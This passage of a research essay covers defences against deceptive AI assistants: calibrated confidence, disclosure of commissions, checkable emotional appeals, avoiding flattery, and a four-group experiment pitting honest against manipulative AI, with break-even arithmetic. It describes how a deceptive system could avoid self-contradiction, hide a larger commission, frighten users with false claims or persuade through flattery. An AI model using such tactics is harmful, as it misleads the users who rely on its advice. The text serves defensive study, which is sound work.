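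Long explanations are also easy for a deceptive system to produce. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In one example, the assistant said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures showing that about half do. A system could help by pointing out such contradictions, though a deceptive one would try to avoid contradicting itself.

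Accurate statements of uncertainty are harder to use than sources. A system is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Most also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was correct.

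On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence indicator affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. It raised ratings of both correct and incorrect answers. A calibrated indicator could help people slightly, and a misleading one could harm them about as much. In interviews, some people took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it to mean how much of the answer was accurate or came from the cited source.

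Disclosing uncertainty may also put an honest system at a disadvantage. When Li and Aral highlighted the parts of an answer where the AI's confidence was high or low, people trusted it less than an answer without highlighting. A company that discloses uncertainty could lose users to one that hides it, unless people learn to value the disclosure.

People can learn to interpret an AI's confidence when they get regular feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge over 50 trials whether an AI was right. The task appeared to involve comparing the numbers of colored dots on a screen, but the numbers were equal, so only the AI's stated confidence could help. People saw the correct answer after every trial. When the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, they accepted 72 percent of its correct answers and 48 percent of its wrong ones in the first ten trials.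 In the last ten, they accepted 90 and 18 percent, so d′, a measure of how well they told correct answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.63 to 2.20. People also learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident. But when high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44 percent of people failed to learn the pattern well.

Everyday users seldom get such clear feedback, and a short record can mislead them. An AI that is right 70 percent of the time still has about a 15 percent chance of getting at least nine of ten answers right, and that record could seem to justify a claim of 90 percent confidence. Independent evaluators can test thousands of answers and publish the results. Evaluators should include questions on which the developer has something to gain, because a deceptive system could be accurate on everything else.

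An AI system can disclose who pays for it, what it is trying to achieve and whether anyone benefits if the user follows its advice. A shopping assistant might say that it earns a commission on two of the three products it recommends. Users would then know where to be careful and could still accept its advice about the third. A deceptive assistant could disclose a small commission and conceal a larger one, so users also need an independent record of such payments. Anyone testing these disclosures should measure whether people reject only the biased advice, because a general fall in trust would not show that the disclosures had worked.

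Emotional language is easier to judge when the system states the fact behind it. A health chatbot might say, "This is worrying because the mole has changed shape, so please have a doctor look at it this week." The user can check whether the mole has changed and whether such changes need attention. "I'd be heartbroken if you ignored this" gives the user nothing to check. A deceptive chatbot can still use a false claim to frighten the user, but it risks the user checking the claim and finding that it is false.

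Honest AI systems also need to be careful with praise. When Jones and colleagues analyzed their conversations between advisors and participants, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. Successful advisors may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that flattery caused their success. But an honest system can easily avoid flattery by praising something specific in the user's work, or by leaving praise out.

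### A test with honest and manipulative AI

A fair test of any of these defences needs four groups. Researchers would randomly assign people to an honest or a manipulative AI, and either give them the defence or not. Jones and colleagues used a similar design to compare helpful and unhelpful AI advisors, with and without feedback.

The honest and manipulative AI systems should cover the same subjects and use similarly warm and confident language. Otherwise, people could tell them apart by a difference in style that they wouldn't find in daily life. Some honest replies should include fitting emotional appeals, and some manipulative replies should include invented sources and false statements of confidence. The main outcome should be what people do, such as whether they take advice that researchers know to be good or bad, because the trust people report may not match their choices.

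Suppose the test had these results:

| Advice people rejected | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative AI's bad advice | 40% | 65% |
| Honest AI's good advice | 20% | 23% |

With the defence, people are considerably better at telling manipulative advice from good advice, with d′ rising from 0.59 to 1.12. But if 50 of 1,000 pieces of advice are manipulative, they reject 12.5 more of the manipulative pieces and 28.5 more of the good ones. The defence is therefore worthwhile only if following manipulative advice does at least 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

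Researchers can use the same reasoning to set a limit on lost trust before the test begins. If p is the base rate, the defence breaks even when

rise in false-alarm rate = rise in hit rate × [p/(1 − p)] × (harm of a miss / harm of a false alarm)

Suppose a defence raises the hit rate by 25 points at a base rate of 5 percent. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the defence breaks even when the false-alarm rate rises by about 1.3 points. If a miss is ten times as harmful, it breaks even at about 13 points. Researchers should set the limit below the break-even point, since a defence that only breaks even isn't worth the effort.

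The test then has to rule out a loss larger than the limit, which is harder than failing to find a significant loss. If an experiment had 30 people in each group, each making one decision, and the false-alarm rate was 20 percent in both groups, it still couldn't exclude a rise of 20 points. To have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a 5-point rise when the defence has no effect on the rate, an experiment would need about 1,000 people in each of the two honest-AI groups. Ruling out a 1-point rise would need about 25,000 in each group, unless each person made many decisions.

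Half of the people in this design would meet a manipulative AI, which makes it efficient for measuring both error rates but unlike daily life. Researchers can apply the measured rates to a realistic share of manipulative advice, as in the example above, but people may behave differently when manipulation is rare. A second stage should therefore have people use an AI for several weeks, with only a small share of its replies being manipulative. This would show whether people start to ignore a live warning after too many false alarms, or stop checking sources when the sources nearly always prove sound.

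The follow-up should measure the hit rate and the false-alarm rate again after several weeks, with new examples and without reminding people of the training. If the hit rate has fallen back to its old level but the false-alarm rate is still above its own, the defence is by then doing only harm, even if the first test was a success. Researchers should also wait until after this follow-up to tell people which AI was manipulative, because knowing this could change how much they trust AI in general.
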